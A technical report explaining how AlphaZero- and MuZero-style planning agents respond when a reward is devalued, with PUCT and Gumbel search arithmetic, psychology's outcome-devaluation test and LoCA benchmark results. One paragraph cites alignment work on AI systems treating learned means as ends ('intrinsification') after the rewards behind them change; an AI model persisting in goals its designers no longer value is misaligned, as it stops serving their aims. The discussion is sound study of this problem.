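# Whether agents trained to imitate their own planning still respond when rewards change

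## How an agent learns to imitate its own search

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from rewards. Some of the best-known agents also plan. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero use a model of the game to look ahead before each move, then train a neural network on the results of that search. The network learns to give immediately an answer that the search needed hundreds of simulations to reach. This works very well while the rewards stay the same. If an outcome loses its value, the network still reflects planning done under the old rewards, while the search can in principle find new answers. Whether the agent changes its behavior depends on how it combines the network and the search.

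### A maze with two rewards

An agent moves through a maze of four squares: a start, a junction one step ahead, and a dead end on either side of the junction. The left dead end holds cheese and the right one holds a cracker. The agent's square is its *state*, and a step in a given direction is an *action*. Reaching the cheese gives a *reward* of 1, reaching the cracker gives 0.5, and either one ends the episode. All other steps give no reward. A *discount*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on. From the start, the route to the cheese has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the route to the cracker has a return of 0.45.

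A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The usual symbols, as in Bista (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, are s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward, π for a policy and V for a value. A state's value depends on both the policy and the rewards. An agent that tosses a coin at the junction gets 0.75 from there on average, and one that always turns left gets 1. If the cheese becomes worthless, the junction's value for the always-left agent drops from 1 to 0, even though the layout and the policy are the same.

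An agent can choose the left turn in two ways. It can use stored answers from a *policy network*, which outputs action probabilities for the current state, and a *value network*, which estimates the total future reward. It can also *replan*, which means computing a new choice from the current reward and a model that predicts the next state and the reward of each step. Replanning takes almost no computation in a four-square maze but a lot in chess. *Distillation* (also known as amortization) is meant to avoid that computation by training a network to output directly what a long search would have chosen.

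### One turn of expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) coined the term *expert iteration* for a loop in which a fast policy network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate a slow tree search, the "expert". The expert then searches again with the improved apprentice as its guide.

The agent plans with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current state, follows promising actions down the tree, adds a new position at the edge, and passes an estimate of that position's value back up the path. Later simulations choose branches with high estimates more often. The *simulation budget* is the maximum number of simulations the search can run before the agent acts. When the budget runs out, the search returns how often it took each action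 from the current state.

At the junction, the agent starts with a budget of 100 simulations and an untrained network that gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. The search uses these probabilities as a *prior*, giving a larger exploration bonus to actions with higher prior probability (AlphaZero and MuZero use a version of this rule called PUCT). At first the simulations split about evenly. But the left branch keeps returning 1 and the right branch 0.5, so the search shifts to the left and finishes with, say, 88 visits to the left and 12 to the right. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 0.88 and 0.12. The next search starts from a prior that already favours left, and its counts are even more uneven, perhaps 96 to 4. Those counts become the next training target. Meanwhile, the value network trains on the returns from the agent's real moves through the maze, and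 its estimate for the junction rises towards 1.

For the policy network, Anthony and colleagues minimise this loss at each state s:

−Σₐ [n(s,a) / n(s)] · log π(a|s)

Here n(s,a) is the number of times the search took action a, and n(s) is the total number of visits. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the visit proportions. The formula does not include reward. The cheese affected the counts through the search, but the network trains only on the counts, which don't record why left was the better turn.

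Anthony and colleagues tested both halves of the loop in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. After training on targets from a 10,000-simulation search, with three extra rounds of data, the policy network won 87 of 162 games against that search without any lookahead. When they added the network to the search as a prior, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The prior therefore helped far more than doubling the simulations, and a large part of the guided search's strength came from what the network had already learned.

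The loop depends on the search being better than the network that guides it. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) point out in *MiniZero* that neither AlphaZero nor MuZero guarantees an improved policy unless the search evaluates every action available at the current state. With few simulations, the search may never try an action to which the network gives a very low probability. This is a modest concern in ordinary training, but a larger one if a change in rewards has just made that action the best.

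### AlphaZero has the rules and MuZero learns a model

AlphaZero is expert iteration on a grand scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting each time from random play. A single network takes the board position s and has two outputs: a vector p of move probabilities and a number v that estimates the final result. At every move of every training game the agent runs a search and draws its move from the search's probabilities, π. At the end the rules score the game as z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

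(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second is the imitation term from before, and the third keeps the weights small. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the time, searched 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to concentrate the search on a few promising lines.

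AlphaZero has a perfect simulator of the game, so it doesn't have to learn what each move does. The simulator supplies the next position and the legal moves, and detects when the game is over. The search uses the simulator's true score when a simulation reaches the end of a game, and the value network's estimate when it stops earlier. Using such an estimate in place of the rewards beyond the point where a search stops is called *bootstrapping*.

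In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), MuZero plans without a simulator, using three functions that it learns together. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. This reward output is the *reward model*. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, much as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs entirely on hidden states, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

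To train the agent, they take a stretch of recorded play starting at time t, feed the actions from it into the model one after another for K steps (five, in their experiments), and compare the predictions at each step with what happened:

Σₖ [ reward loss(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + value loss(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + policy loss(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²,  for k = 0, …, K

The reward prediction r should match the observed reward u, and the move probabilities p should match the search's visit proportions π. The value prediction v should match a target z, which in Atari is

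zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿVₜ₊ₙ

The value network's training target is the real reward from the next n steps (ten in most of the Atari runs) plus V, the value the search computed after those steps. The network therefore learns partly from real rewards and partly from the agent's own estimates. In board games, the target is the final result of the game.

No term in this loss trains the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted *value equivalence*, meaning that an imagined sequence of actions should add up to the same reward as the corresponding real one. The model can therefore drop any detail that did not affect reward, value or policy during training, even one that could start to matter later.

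In board games, reward comes only at the end, and Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on them without a reward loss. MuZero's search takes the value of a win from its value network, even when the game is finished, whereas AlphaZero's search uses the game's actual result.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero in Atari | MuZero in board games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards inside the search | True score from the rules, at finished games | Predictions of the reward model | None; training omits the reward loss |
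| Worth of what lies beyond the search | Value network | Value network | Value network |
| Actions the search favours at first | Policy network | Policy network | Policy network |

An experimenter could make checkmate worthless in AlphaZero by editing one line of its rules. Chess-playing MuZero has no such line, so the experimenter would have to retrain its value network.

### The test that psychologists use

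Psychologists had a method for distinguishing stored answers from newly computed ones long before these programs existed. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter lowers the value of a learned outcome and then checks whether the behaviour that leads to it declines before any retraining. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the classic version. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. In a separate phase, the experimenter pairs the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick and averse to the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on different days, so it forms no aversion. Finally, both groups get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food.

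If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they must have been pressing because they expected a pellet and wanted it, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour. If they press just as much, the pressing is a habit, set off by the sight of the lever even though the rat would refuse the pellet if offered it. Longer training can turn goal-directed pressing into a habit, but doesn't always. Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill before the test, as in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, where the mice had 45 minutes' access to the flavour they had earned in training.

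The lever must deliver no pellets during the test. If it did, the rat would press, receive something disgusting, and press less next time. Any learner would do the same, even one with no idea what the lever produces, because the bad result would directly follow the press. The drop in pressing therefore wouldn't show whether the rat had used its knowledge of the outcome. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that the outcome is withheld because delivering it would allow new reinforcement learning. Pressing for nothing also discourages rats, but it discourages both groups, so the comparison with the controls accounts for it.

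The design is easy to simulate. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* does so in three phases. First, the agent learns to press a lever and then collect a food worth 1. Next, pairing the food with poison lowers its value to −1. The last phase measures what the agent does.

Neuroscientists have often linked goal-directed behaviour to planning with a model, and habit to "model-free" learning, which stores values from past rewards and doesn't look ahead. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that newer accounts question the link between habit and model-free learning, and trace habits to repetition alone. In an agent like AlphaZero, the value network stores past results, as in the older account of habit. The policy network is closer to the newer account, since it trains on what the search chose, regardless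 of the reward that followed.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue their designers' aims, also worry that behaviour a system learned as a means may outlast the reward that justified it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the process by which a means becomes an end in itself "intrinsification", and describes its discussion as speculative. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues, using a worked example, that methods that infer a person's goals from their choices tend to assign reward to states that are only steps towards something good, and that in some environments an agent acting on such a reward produces very bad outcomes. These are errors in learning what people want, so the argument applies to distilled policies only by analogy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the present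 question. It trained agents on one goal after another and found that features which recurred across the goals grew stronger and made it harder for the agents to come to value new ones.

### Three ways for a reward to change

A *frozen network* is a trained network whose weights no longer update, so its output can change only if its input does. If a frozen policy network receives only the state, and the state looks the same as before, it gives the same action probabilities as before, whatever the cheese is now worth. This follows from the definition, so no experiment is needed to establish it. MuZero's network is an example. In Atari its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, so a new reward can affect its output only if the change shows on the screen. A visible change, such as mould on the cheese, alters the input, so the network may respond.

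The open question is about the whole agent, that is, its network, its search and any further learning. After the cheese loses its value, the agent may still turn left for at least three reasons, which an observer couldn't tell apart from the turn alone. Its policy network may still give left a probability of 0.96 and steer the search there. Its value network may still assign the junction a value of 1. Or its model may still predict a reward of 1 for entering the left dead end.

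In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) run into the same difficulty with a machine devaluation test that they propose but do not carry out. One copy of an agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Both copies are then tested without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber argue that simple tasks have many solutions, so behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanation. Their design therefore relies on switching off the pathway from cue to response, which requires an agent whose planning and habit components an experimenter can tell apart. AlphaZero and MuZero are unusually good subjects for this because their search is a separate procedure that can be run with a larger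 budget, a smaller one or none.

How the agent learns of the change matters just as much. In the simplest case, someone gives the planner the new reward directly, by editing AlphaZero's scoring rule or overwriting the reward model's prediction for the left dead end, and leaves the policy and value networks unchanged. The agent has nothing to discover, so this tests whether the search can override its prior and value estimates within its search budget.

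Responding to a reward change is harder when the agent must learn about it from experience. If someone swaps the cheese for a worthless copy, the agent has to reach it, receive no reward, and update its reward model, value network and policy network, which need not all change at the same speed. Old data slows these updates. In Atari, MuZero trains on its most recent 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, and just after a change nearly all of them contain the old rewards. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, reruns the search on stored positions with the latest weights. This produces new policy targets without new play, but the recorded rewards remain the old ones. An agent that keeps turning left may therefore be able to replan but not yet have learned that the reward changed. If it learns this by repeatedly walking the whole route from the start, it has had the retraining that the devaluation test is meant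 to prevent. A fair test would limit the new experience to the cheese itself, as the injections did for the rat, and only then return the agent to the start.

The last possibility is to make the goal an input. The policy network is then trained on many pairs of a state and a goal, such as "junction" and "cracker". The argument about frozen networks no longer applies, because changing the goal changes the input. If training taught the network what to do with goals of that kind, it can turn right as soon as the goal switches from cheese to cracker, without updating its weights or running a search.

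## What the search equations predict when the reward changes

When someone gives the planner a new reward directly and leaves both networks unchanged, the agent's choice depends on the arithmetic of the search. We can do most of that arithmetic by hand and get definite predictions before running the agent.

### How PUCT picks a branch

At each position in the tree, a simulation takes the action with the highest PUCT score. Schrittwieser and colleagues give MuZero's version as

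score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) · [√N / (1 + N(a))] · c,  with c = 1.25 + log[(N + 19,653) / 19,652]

Here N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken action a from this position, and N is the total over all actions. P(a) is the policy prior. Q(a) is the average return of the simulations that took a. Each of those returns combines the rewards predicted along the simulated path with the value network's estimate v at the position where the path stopped, l steps ahead:

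G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv

A new reward enters the score only through the r terms. Both v and P come from networks that trained under the old rewards.

The second part of the score, the exploration bonus, is proportional to the prior, grows with √N as the search goes on, and shrinks each time a simulation takes the action. The factor c hardly changes in a normal search, rising from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. An action that no simulation has taken has no average return, so MuZero sets its Q to 0, and its score is the bonus alone until its first visit.

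### When the prior favours the old action

The figures in this example are the author's own calculation from PUCT, not experimental results. An agent chooses between two actions. A reward change has cut the value of the action it used to prefer to 0.25, and the alternative is worth 0.5. Every simulation returns exactly these values, so neither the value network nor the model introduces any error. The constant c stays at 1.25. After training under the old reward, the policy network gives the previously preferred action a prior of 0.99 and the alternative 0.01.

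The first simulations all take the old action. After N of them the two scores are

alternative: 0 + 1.25 × 0.01 × √N
old action: 0.25 + 1.25 × 0.99 × √N / (1 + N)

After 100 simulations, the alternative scores 0.125 and the old action 0.37. The alternative catches up only after about 580 simulations, when both score close to 0.30. If the alternative's prior is 0.001, the search first visits it after about 42,000 simulations.

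The old action's bonus becomes small in a long search. Ignoring it, the alternative needs 1.25 × P × √N to exceed 0.25, so N must exceed 0.04/P². That gives 400 simulations for a prior of 0.01 and 40,000 for 0.001. The threshold therefore grows roughly with the inverse square of the prior. In the exact figures, a tenfold drop in the prior multiplies the threshold by 72 rather than 100, because the old action's bonus still matters in the shorter search. MuZero's board-game budget of 800 simulations is enough for a prior of 0.01 but far too small for 0.001. With its Atari budget of 50, the alternative needs a prior of about 0.05 to get any visits.

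The search moves away from a worthless outcome sooner than from a mediocre one. If the old action is now worth 0, the two Q terms are equal and only the bonuses matter. The alternative then gets its first visit after about 100 simulations if its prior is 0.01, and after about 1,000 if its prior is 0.001. If the outcome has become harmful, at −1, the alternative gets its first visit after one simulation of the old action. A test that makes the outcome harmful is therefore much easier for plain PUCT than one that only makes it second best.

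A first visit to the alternative doesn't change what the agent does, because the agent acts on visit counts. In the example, every simulation after the 581st goes to the alternative, but it doesn't overtake the old action until about 1,160 simulations. A search that stops at 800 ends with 581 visits to the old action and 219 to the alternative. An agent that plays the most-visited action keeps playing the old one, and an agent that samples in proportion to visits switches 27% of the time. In Atari, MuZero raises the counts to the power 1/T before sampling, and T falls from 1 to 0.25 over training. At T = 0.25, an action with 27% of the visits is played only 2% of the time.

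If learning resumes, the visit counts become the next training target. After 800 simulations, the target for the alternative is 0.27, far above its prior of 0.01, so a few rounds of training would probably fix the problem. After 50 simulations, the target is 0, so training lowers the prior further. Whether training corrects or entrenches a stale prior depends on whether the simulation budget exceeds the threshold, so it matters whether the prior keeps sharpening as training goes on.

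Three details of MuZero change these figures. The slow growth of c has the smallest effect, lowering the two thresholds to about 560 and 19,000.

Value normalisation has a larger effect, and in the other direction. Atari games have very different scoring scales, so MuZero rescales each Q using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far:

Q̄ = (Q − min) / (max − min)

Before the alternative's first visit, the tree contains only the old action's branch. The old action's devalued 0.25 may well be the highest value in that branch, in which case rescaling brings it close to 1 and the score no longer reflects the size of the loss. If the old action scores exactly 1, the threshold for first trying an alternative with a prior of 0.01 rises from 580 simulations to about 6,600, or about 4,800 if c grows as in MuZero. This is the extreme case, because higher values deeper in the branch would pull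 the old action's score below 1.

The third detail, which favors the alternative, is that AlphaZero and MuZero mix random noise into the prior at the root, the position from which the agent is about to move, during training. If the noise raises the alternative's prior from 0.001 to 0.01, the threshold falls from 42,000 simulations to 580. The noise doesn't help with choices deeper in the tree, or when the agent is tested with the noise switched off.

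### When the value estimates are out of date

A stale value network causes a different failure, which a larger simulation budget may not fix. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which supplies the rewards for this second example. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2. The reward at T1 is first 4 and later 1, while the reward at T2 is always 2. The discount is 0.97. The distances and the calculation were again made for this report. From the agent's position, the reward at T1 is delayed by ten steps and the reward at T2 by fourteen.

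Before the change, the route to T1 was worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.95. It is now worth 0.74, and the route to T2 is worth 2 × 0.97¹⁴ = 1.31, so the agent should go to T2. Suppose its reward model already has the new reward, its prior is even, and its search looks five steps ahead. No five-step path reaches either end point, so all the r terms are zero and the return of each path is 0.97⁵ × v. The frozen value network still gives 4 × 0.97⁵ = 3.43 for the state five steps closer to T1, so the path towards T1 scores 0.97⁵ × 3.43 = 2.95. The path towards T2 scores 1.31 if the network's values on that side reflect only T2, so the agent sets off for T1 even though its reward model is correct.

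The figure of 1.31 favours the agent. Under the old rewards, the best plan from a square near the middle was to go to T1, even from a few steps on the T2 side. A value network that had learned this would score the path towards T2 at 2.18, counting five steps out, five steps back and the old reward of 4. Both scores are below 2.95, but the outdated reward still raises the value of every square from which the agent used to head for T1, including squares on the way to T2.

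Enough simulations solved the problem in the first example, but here a million simulations of five steps each would return the same 2.95. The search has to go deeper, which takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. With four moves per square, there are about a million ten-step paths. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, consider dropping the prior and exploring evenly. They point out that the tree would still depend on the learned value function, and would branch so much that the agent couldn't look far ahead. They suggest that a greedier search may work better, because following the estimates down a narrow path reveals their errors sooner. In the LoCA example, a search that goes straight towards T1 could reach it on its tenth simulation.

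Even reaching T1 may not solve the problem. From one step away, entering T1 is now worth 0.97. But a simulated path that steps back and forth outside for five steps scores about 3.2, because it ends on a square that the network still values at nearly 4. The simulation doesn't correct this estimate, since the path never collects the predicted reward. Tamassia and Böhmer describe the same problem with a door that was open in training and is now closed. An agent can simulate bumping into the door repeatedly, and the wrong estimate falls only through discounting. With a discount of 0.97, a path would need 46 steps before an estimated reward of 4 was worth less than an actual reward of 1.

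If training resumes, the correction spreads outwards from T1. If each value target includes ten steps of real reward, as in most of MuZero's Atari runs, the target for a state thirty steps from T1 never includes the new reward directly. That state's value estimate improves only after the estimates for states closer to T1 have improved.

### A penalty for leaving the prior

PUCT began as a hand-made rule. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem, which makes the influence of the prior easier to measure. Let y be a set of action probabilities. The visit proportions of the search track the y that maximises

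Σₐ Q(a)·y(a) − λ · Σₐ P(a)·log[P(a) / y(a)],  with λ = c√N / (k + N)

where k is the number of actions. The first sum is the average value of acting according to y. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y drops an action that the prior includes. The whole expression says "choose valuable actions, but pay a price for leaving the prior". The price, λ, shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so sixteen times as many simulations make it about four times smaller.

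The exact solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies it to the two-action example, with values of 0.25 and 0.5 and a prior of 0.01 on the alternative. The author calculated the figures with c = 1.25.

| Simulations | λ | Alternative's probability in the exact solution | Alternative's share of PUCT visits |
|---|---|---|---|
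| 50 | 0.17 | 34% | 0% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 83% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 95% | 94% |

With 10,000 simulations the two columns agree, as expected from Grill and colleagues' result. With 50 they are far apart, because the exact solution uses the alternative's true value of 0.5, while PUCT has never tried the alternative and scores it 0. If the formula also uses 0, the alternative's probability at 50 simulations is only 0.4%, close to the zero visits it gets. The penalty is therefore fairly mild even with few simulations, and the agent stays on the old action because it never finds out what the alternative is worth.

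Grill and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of visit counts, noting that some actions need a large budget to be sampled even once. They also note that after a search finds something valuable, many more simulations may pass before the visit counts reflect it, which is the second half of the delay in the example, between simulations 580 and 1,160. Their modified MuZero computes the exact solution and uses it to search, act and train. It samples its simulated actions from the probabilities in that solution, so by the same kind of calculation, about one in five 50-simulation searches would try the alternative. Once a search had tried it, the alternative's probability would jump to 34% without more visits.

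They compared this version with ordinary MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. It did much better than MuZero with 5 simulations per move, and about as well from around 24 upwards. These runs show that the method depends less on the simulation budget, but the rewards never changed during them, so any benefit after a devaluation remains a prediction.

Relying on the prior also has a benefit. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the prior steers the search towards actions for which MuZero's learned model is more accurate. An agent that ignored its prior after a reward change could find the new best action, but it could also be misled by the model's errors.

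More simulations shrink λ, which reduces the influence of a stale prior and makes the agent rely more on Q. Because Q contains the value network's estimates, any errors in Q also have more influence on the agent's choice. In the LoCA example, if the search stays within five steps, more simulations would make the agent more certain to head for T1.

### Does Gumbel MuZero solve the problem?

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, set out to fix the failure to try unlikely actions. In their example, three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search can run only two simulations. Acting directly on the network's probabilities earns 0.2 on average. Searching the two most probable actions and picking the better one earns 0, so planning makes the agent worse. A reward change that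 moves the best outcome to an action the network rarely picks creates a similar situation.

Their variant, Gumbel MuZero, changes how the search treats the root. It adds a random number g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's prior and keeps the m actions with the highest totals. This amounts to drawing m different actions at random according to the prior, without putting any back. The search then gives all of them equal numbers of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats until the budget runs out. It picks the remaining action with the highest

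g(a) + log P(a) + (50 + most visits) · b · Q(a)

where "most visits" is the count of the most-visited action and b is a constant that sets how much value matters relative to the prior.

In the two-action example, drawing actions without replacement removes the first-visit threshold. With two simulations, the search tries both actions, whatever their priors. Atari has at most 18 actions, and Danihelka and colleagues sample up to 18, so MuZero's usual 50 simulations would cover them all. Go has far more actions than samples, but drawing without replacement still helps a great deal. Suppose the old move has a prior of 0.97 and thirty others have 0.001 each. Sixteen draws will almost certainly include the old move and fifteen of the thirty others, so each unlikely move has about an even chance of a visit. With PUCT, a move with that prior could go unvisited for tens of thousands of simulations.

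The prior still affects the final choice, though. An alternative with a prior of 0.01 starts 4.6 behind an action with a prior of 0.99 in log P, and lowering its prior to 0.001 puts it 6.9 behind. In Go and chess, Danihelka and colleagues set b to 1, so a value gap of 0.25 adds at least 12.5, which easily makes up the difference. In Atari they set b to 0.1 and rescale the values, so value can add or subtract only about 5. If the alternative gains the full 5, the agent picks it about 60% of the time with a prior of 0.01, but only 13% of the time with a prior of 0.001. These percentages are this report's own calculation, and they rise with the visit counts. Raising b would reduce the influence of a stale prior, but Danihelka and colleagues found that large values of b hurt performance in the game Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything that matters.

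Gumbel MuZero also trains its policy network differently from AlphaZero, which gives unvisited actions a target probability of zero. Danihelka and colleagues instead fill in an unvisited action's missing value with an estimate of the state's average value, so training doesn't lower the action's probability just because the search never tried it. This makes training less likely to reinforce a stale prior.

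Below the root the changes are smaller. The standard version keeps MuZero's PUCT rule there, so the sampling guarantees a fair chance of being tried only for the first step of a new plan. If the second and third steps are also unlikely, the old thresholds still apply to them. A fuller version replaces PUCT throughout the tree, but its rule still uses the prior. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes Gumbel search as using a regularised rule inside the tree that combines the prior with the values the search has found.

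None of this corrects a stale value network. Danihelka and colleagues prove that the chosen action is on average at least as good as the policy network's, provided the search evaluates actions correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) also lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among the conditions for improvement. In the LoCA example, Gumbel MuZero would try the first step towards T2 at once. But if the search stopped there, the value network would score that step at 2.78, because its estimate still assumes the agent could turn round and collect the old reward of 4. The first step towards T1 would still score higher, at 2.95.

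### How the two failures would look from outside

A standard devaluation test can't tell the two failures apart, but they separate when the experimenter also changes the route.

The maze again has the cheese on the left and the cracker on the right, but now the cheese is worthless, the left-hand passage is blocked, and a longer path leads to the cheese from the right. We assume that the agent's model includes the new layout and that its input at the junction looks the same as before.

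If only the prior is stale, the agent keeps trying to turn left at the junction, even though the way is blocked. Once its search has enough simulations to try turning right, it goes to the cracker and stops there, because its values are correct and it has no incentive to follow the new path to the cheese. This is close to the usual account of habit, which *Hierarchical Action Control* describes as an association between a stimulus and a response.

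If only the value network is stale, the agent turns right, passes the cracker and follows the new path round towards the cheese. It has never taken that route, so it can't be repeating an old action. Of the two failures, only this one would make an observer think that the agent still values the cheese.

This second agent, which has a stale value network, doesn't quite fit the psychological categories of habitual and goal-directed. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a habit system can't change its policy until it directly experiences the long-term consequences. This agent plans a new route at once, but towards stored values that no longer apply. It would therefore look habitual in a devaluation test but goal-directed in a detour test.

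The equations suggest further ways to separate the two:

| What the experimenter changes | Only the prior is stale | Only the value network is stale |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the usual route | Repeats the old move, then goes to the better outcome if the budget is large enough | Takes a new route towards the devalued outcome |
| Gives every action the same prior | Switches to the better outcome | Still heads for the devalued outcome |
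| Adds simulations without adding depth | Switches once past a threshold | Still heads for the devalued outcome |
| Corrects the value network | Still repeats the old move | Switches to the better outcome |

A real agent will usually have both problems at once, because its two networks were trained on the same rewards. Correcting one network may have no visible effect, even if that network was part of the cause. The experimenter would need to test all four combinations of old and corrected networks.

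The agent may stop acting as if it values the outcome once it gets close. If the reward model is correct and the value network stays frozen, the search assigns no value to the cheese itself but still assigns high values to the squares around it. The agent should then approach the cheese and stay nearby without taking it. An agent whose reward model was wrong would go straight to the cheese and take it.

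## Tests in which an agent meets a reward change in one place

So far we have assumed that the planner is given the new reward. In most experiments, the agent has to discover the change itself in one small region and then act on it everywhere else. Van Seijen and colleagues designed the LoCA test for this, and it is now the main test of how planning agents respond when a reward changes. Most well-known agents have done badly on it. In the failures that researchers examined most closely, the agent was planning with the wrong reward rather than acting out of habit.

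### Three phases and a one-way zone

T1 and T2, the end points from the earlier worked example, are on opposite sides of the environment. In Phase 1, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. The agent can start anywhere, and it trains until its model, values and policy stop changing. Because the discount is close to 1, heading for T1 is best from almost every state.

In Phase 2 the reward at T1 drops to 1, and every episode starts inside a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave. Whatever it does, it ends up at T1 and receives a reward of 1. In Phase 3 the agent can start anywhere again, and the reward at T1 is still 1. The agent gets no signal that a new phase has begun.

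The one-way zone has the same purpose as the separate injections in the rat experiment. T2 is now the right choice from nearly every state outside the zone, and the agent has not seen any of those states since the reward changed. To choose correctly at the start of Phase 3, it has to combine the new reward with what it knows about the rest of the environment.

Unlike the poisoned pellets, T1 is still worth something, but it is now second best. In the PUCT calculations, a search with a stale prior had more trouble with an outcome that had become second best than with one that had become harmful.

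During Phase 3 the experimenters pause learning at regular intervals and start the agent roughly halfway between the end points. They record the fraction f of these trials in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. The *LoCA regret* adds up the failures:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction at the i-th evaluation and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose the evaluations are 1,000 steps apart and the fractions are 0, 0.4 and then 1 at every later evaluation. The regret is 1,000 + 600 = 1,600, roughly the number of training steps the agent spent making the wrong choice. An agent that goes to T2 at every evaluation has a regret of 0.

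### Small planners that pass and fail

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on a 25-by-4 grid, with agents simple enough to store everything in tables. One was Sarsa, a model-free method that adjusts the value of each action using the rewards that follow it. Its LoCA regret was 14,920. Another agent learned a model and used it to recompute the value of every square after each step. Its regret was 0, even when the experimenters slowed its model learning tenfold or added an irrelevant variable that made the state space five times larger.

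An ordinary measure of learning speed would not have revealed this difference. When both agents learned the second task without the first two phases, the planner with the enlarged state space had a regret of about 33,000 and Sarsa had about 30,000. Only the LoCA phases showed that the planner could use its model to update its values for other states after a reward changed.

A second experiment on the grid varied how many steps ahead the model predicts. A one-step model predicts the next square from the current square and action. A five-step model predicts where the agent will be five steps later, but it takes only the first action as input, so its prediction depends on the agent behaving as usual for the other four. The LoCA regrets were 1,680 for a one-step model, 24,870 for a two-step model and 34,770 for a five-step model. Without the first two phases, the order was reversed and the five-step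 model did best.

After Phase 1, a five-step prediction has the agent heading to T1, because it always went there. Even if the first step is towards T2, the model predicts that the agent will turn round. The model has learned the old policy, although the agent has no policy network. The agent's behaviour would look like the result of a stale policy, but retraining or removing a policy network could not fix it.

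The one-step model had a regret of 1,680 even though its predictions did not depend on the old policy, because the agent updated only the value of the square it was standing on. It therefore had to walk around in Phase 3 before the new reward affected its values elsewhere.

### MuZero on a hill

For MuZero, van Seijen and colleagues adapted Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 is the top of the hill, and T2 is the bottom, where the car has to be almost at rest. Close to the top, every action pushes the car to the right, so it cannot leave. MuZero had trouble learning to reach T2, so the experimenters started half of the ordinary training episodes in a region around it. The phases lasted 200,000, 5,000 and 40,000 steps, and MuZero ran 50 simulations per move.

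They varied K, the number of steps over which MuZero trains its model, and ε, the share of random noise mixed into the prior at the root of the search. The table gives regrets in thousands. For the last two columns, the agents first trained on a version of the task with scrambled actions, which taught them nothing useful for the real task.

| Agent | LoCA regret, K = 3 | LoCA regret, K = 5 | No useful pretraining, K = 3 | No useful pretraining, K = 5 |
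|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, ε = 0.1 | 5.93 | 6.12 | 20.86 | 14.45 |
| MuZero, ε = 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.46 | 15.21 | 12.16 |
| MuZero, ε = 0.4 | 4.35 | 4.66 | 19.42 | 13.57 |

Sarsa, which has no K or ε, had a LoCA regret of 7.30 and a regret of 12.55 without useful pretraining.

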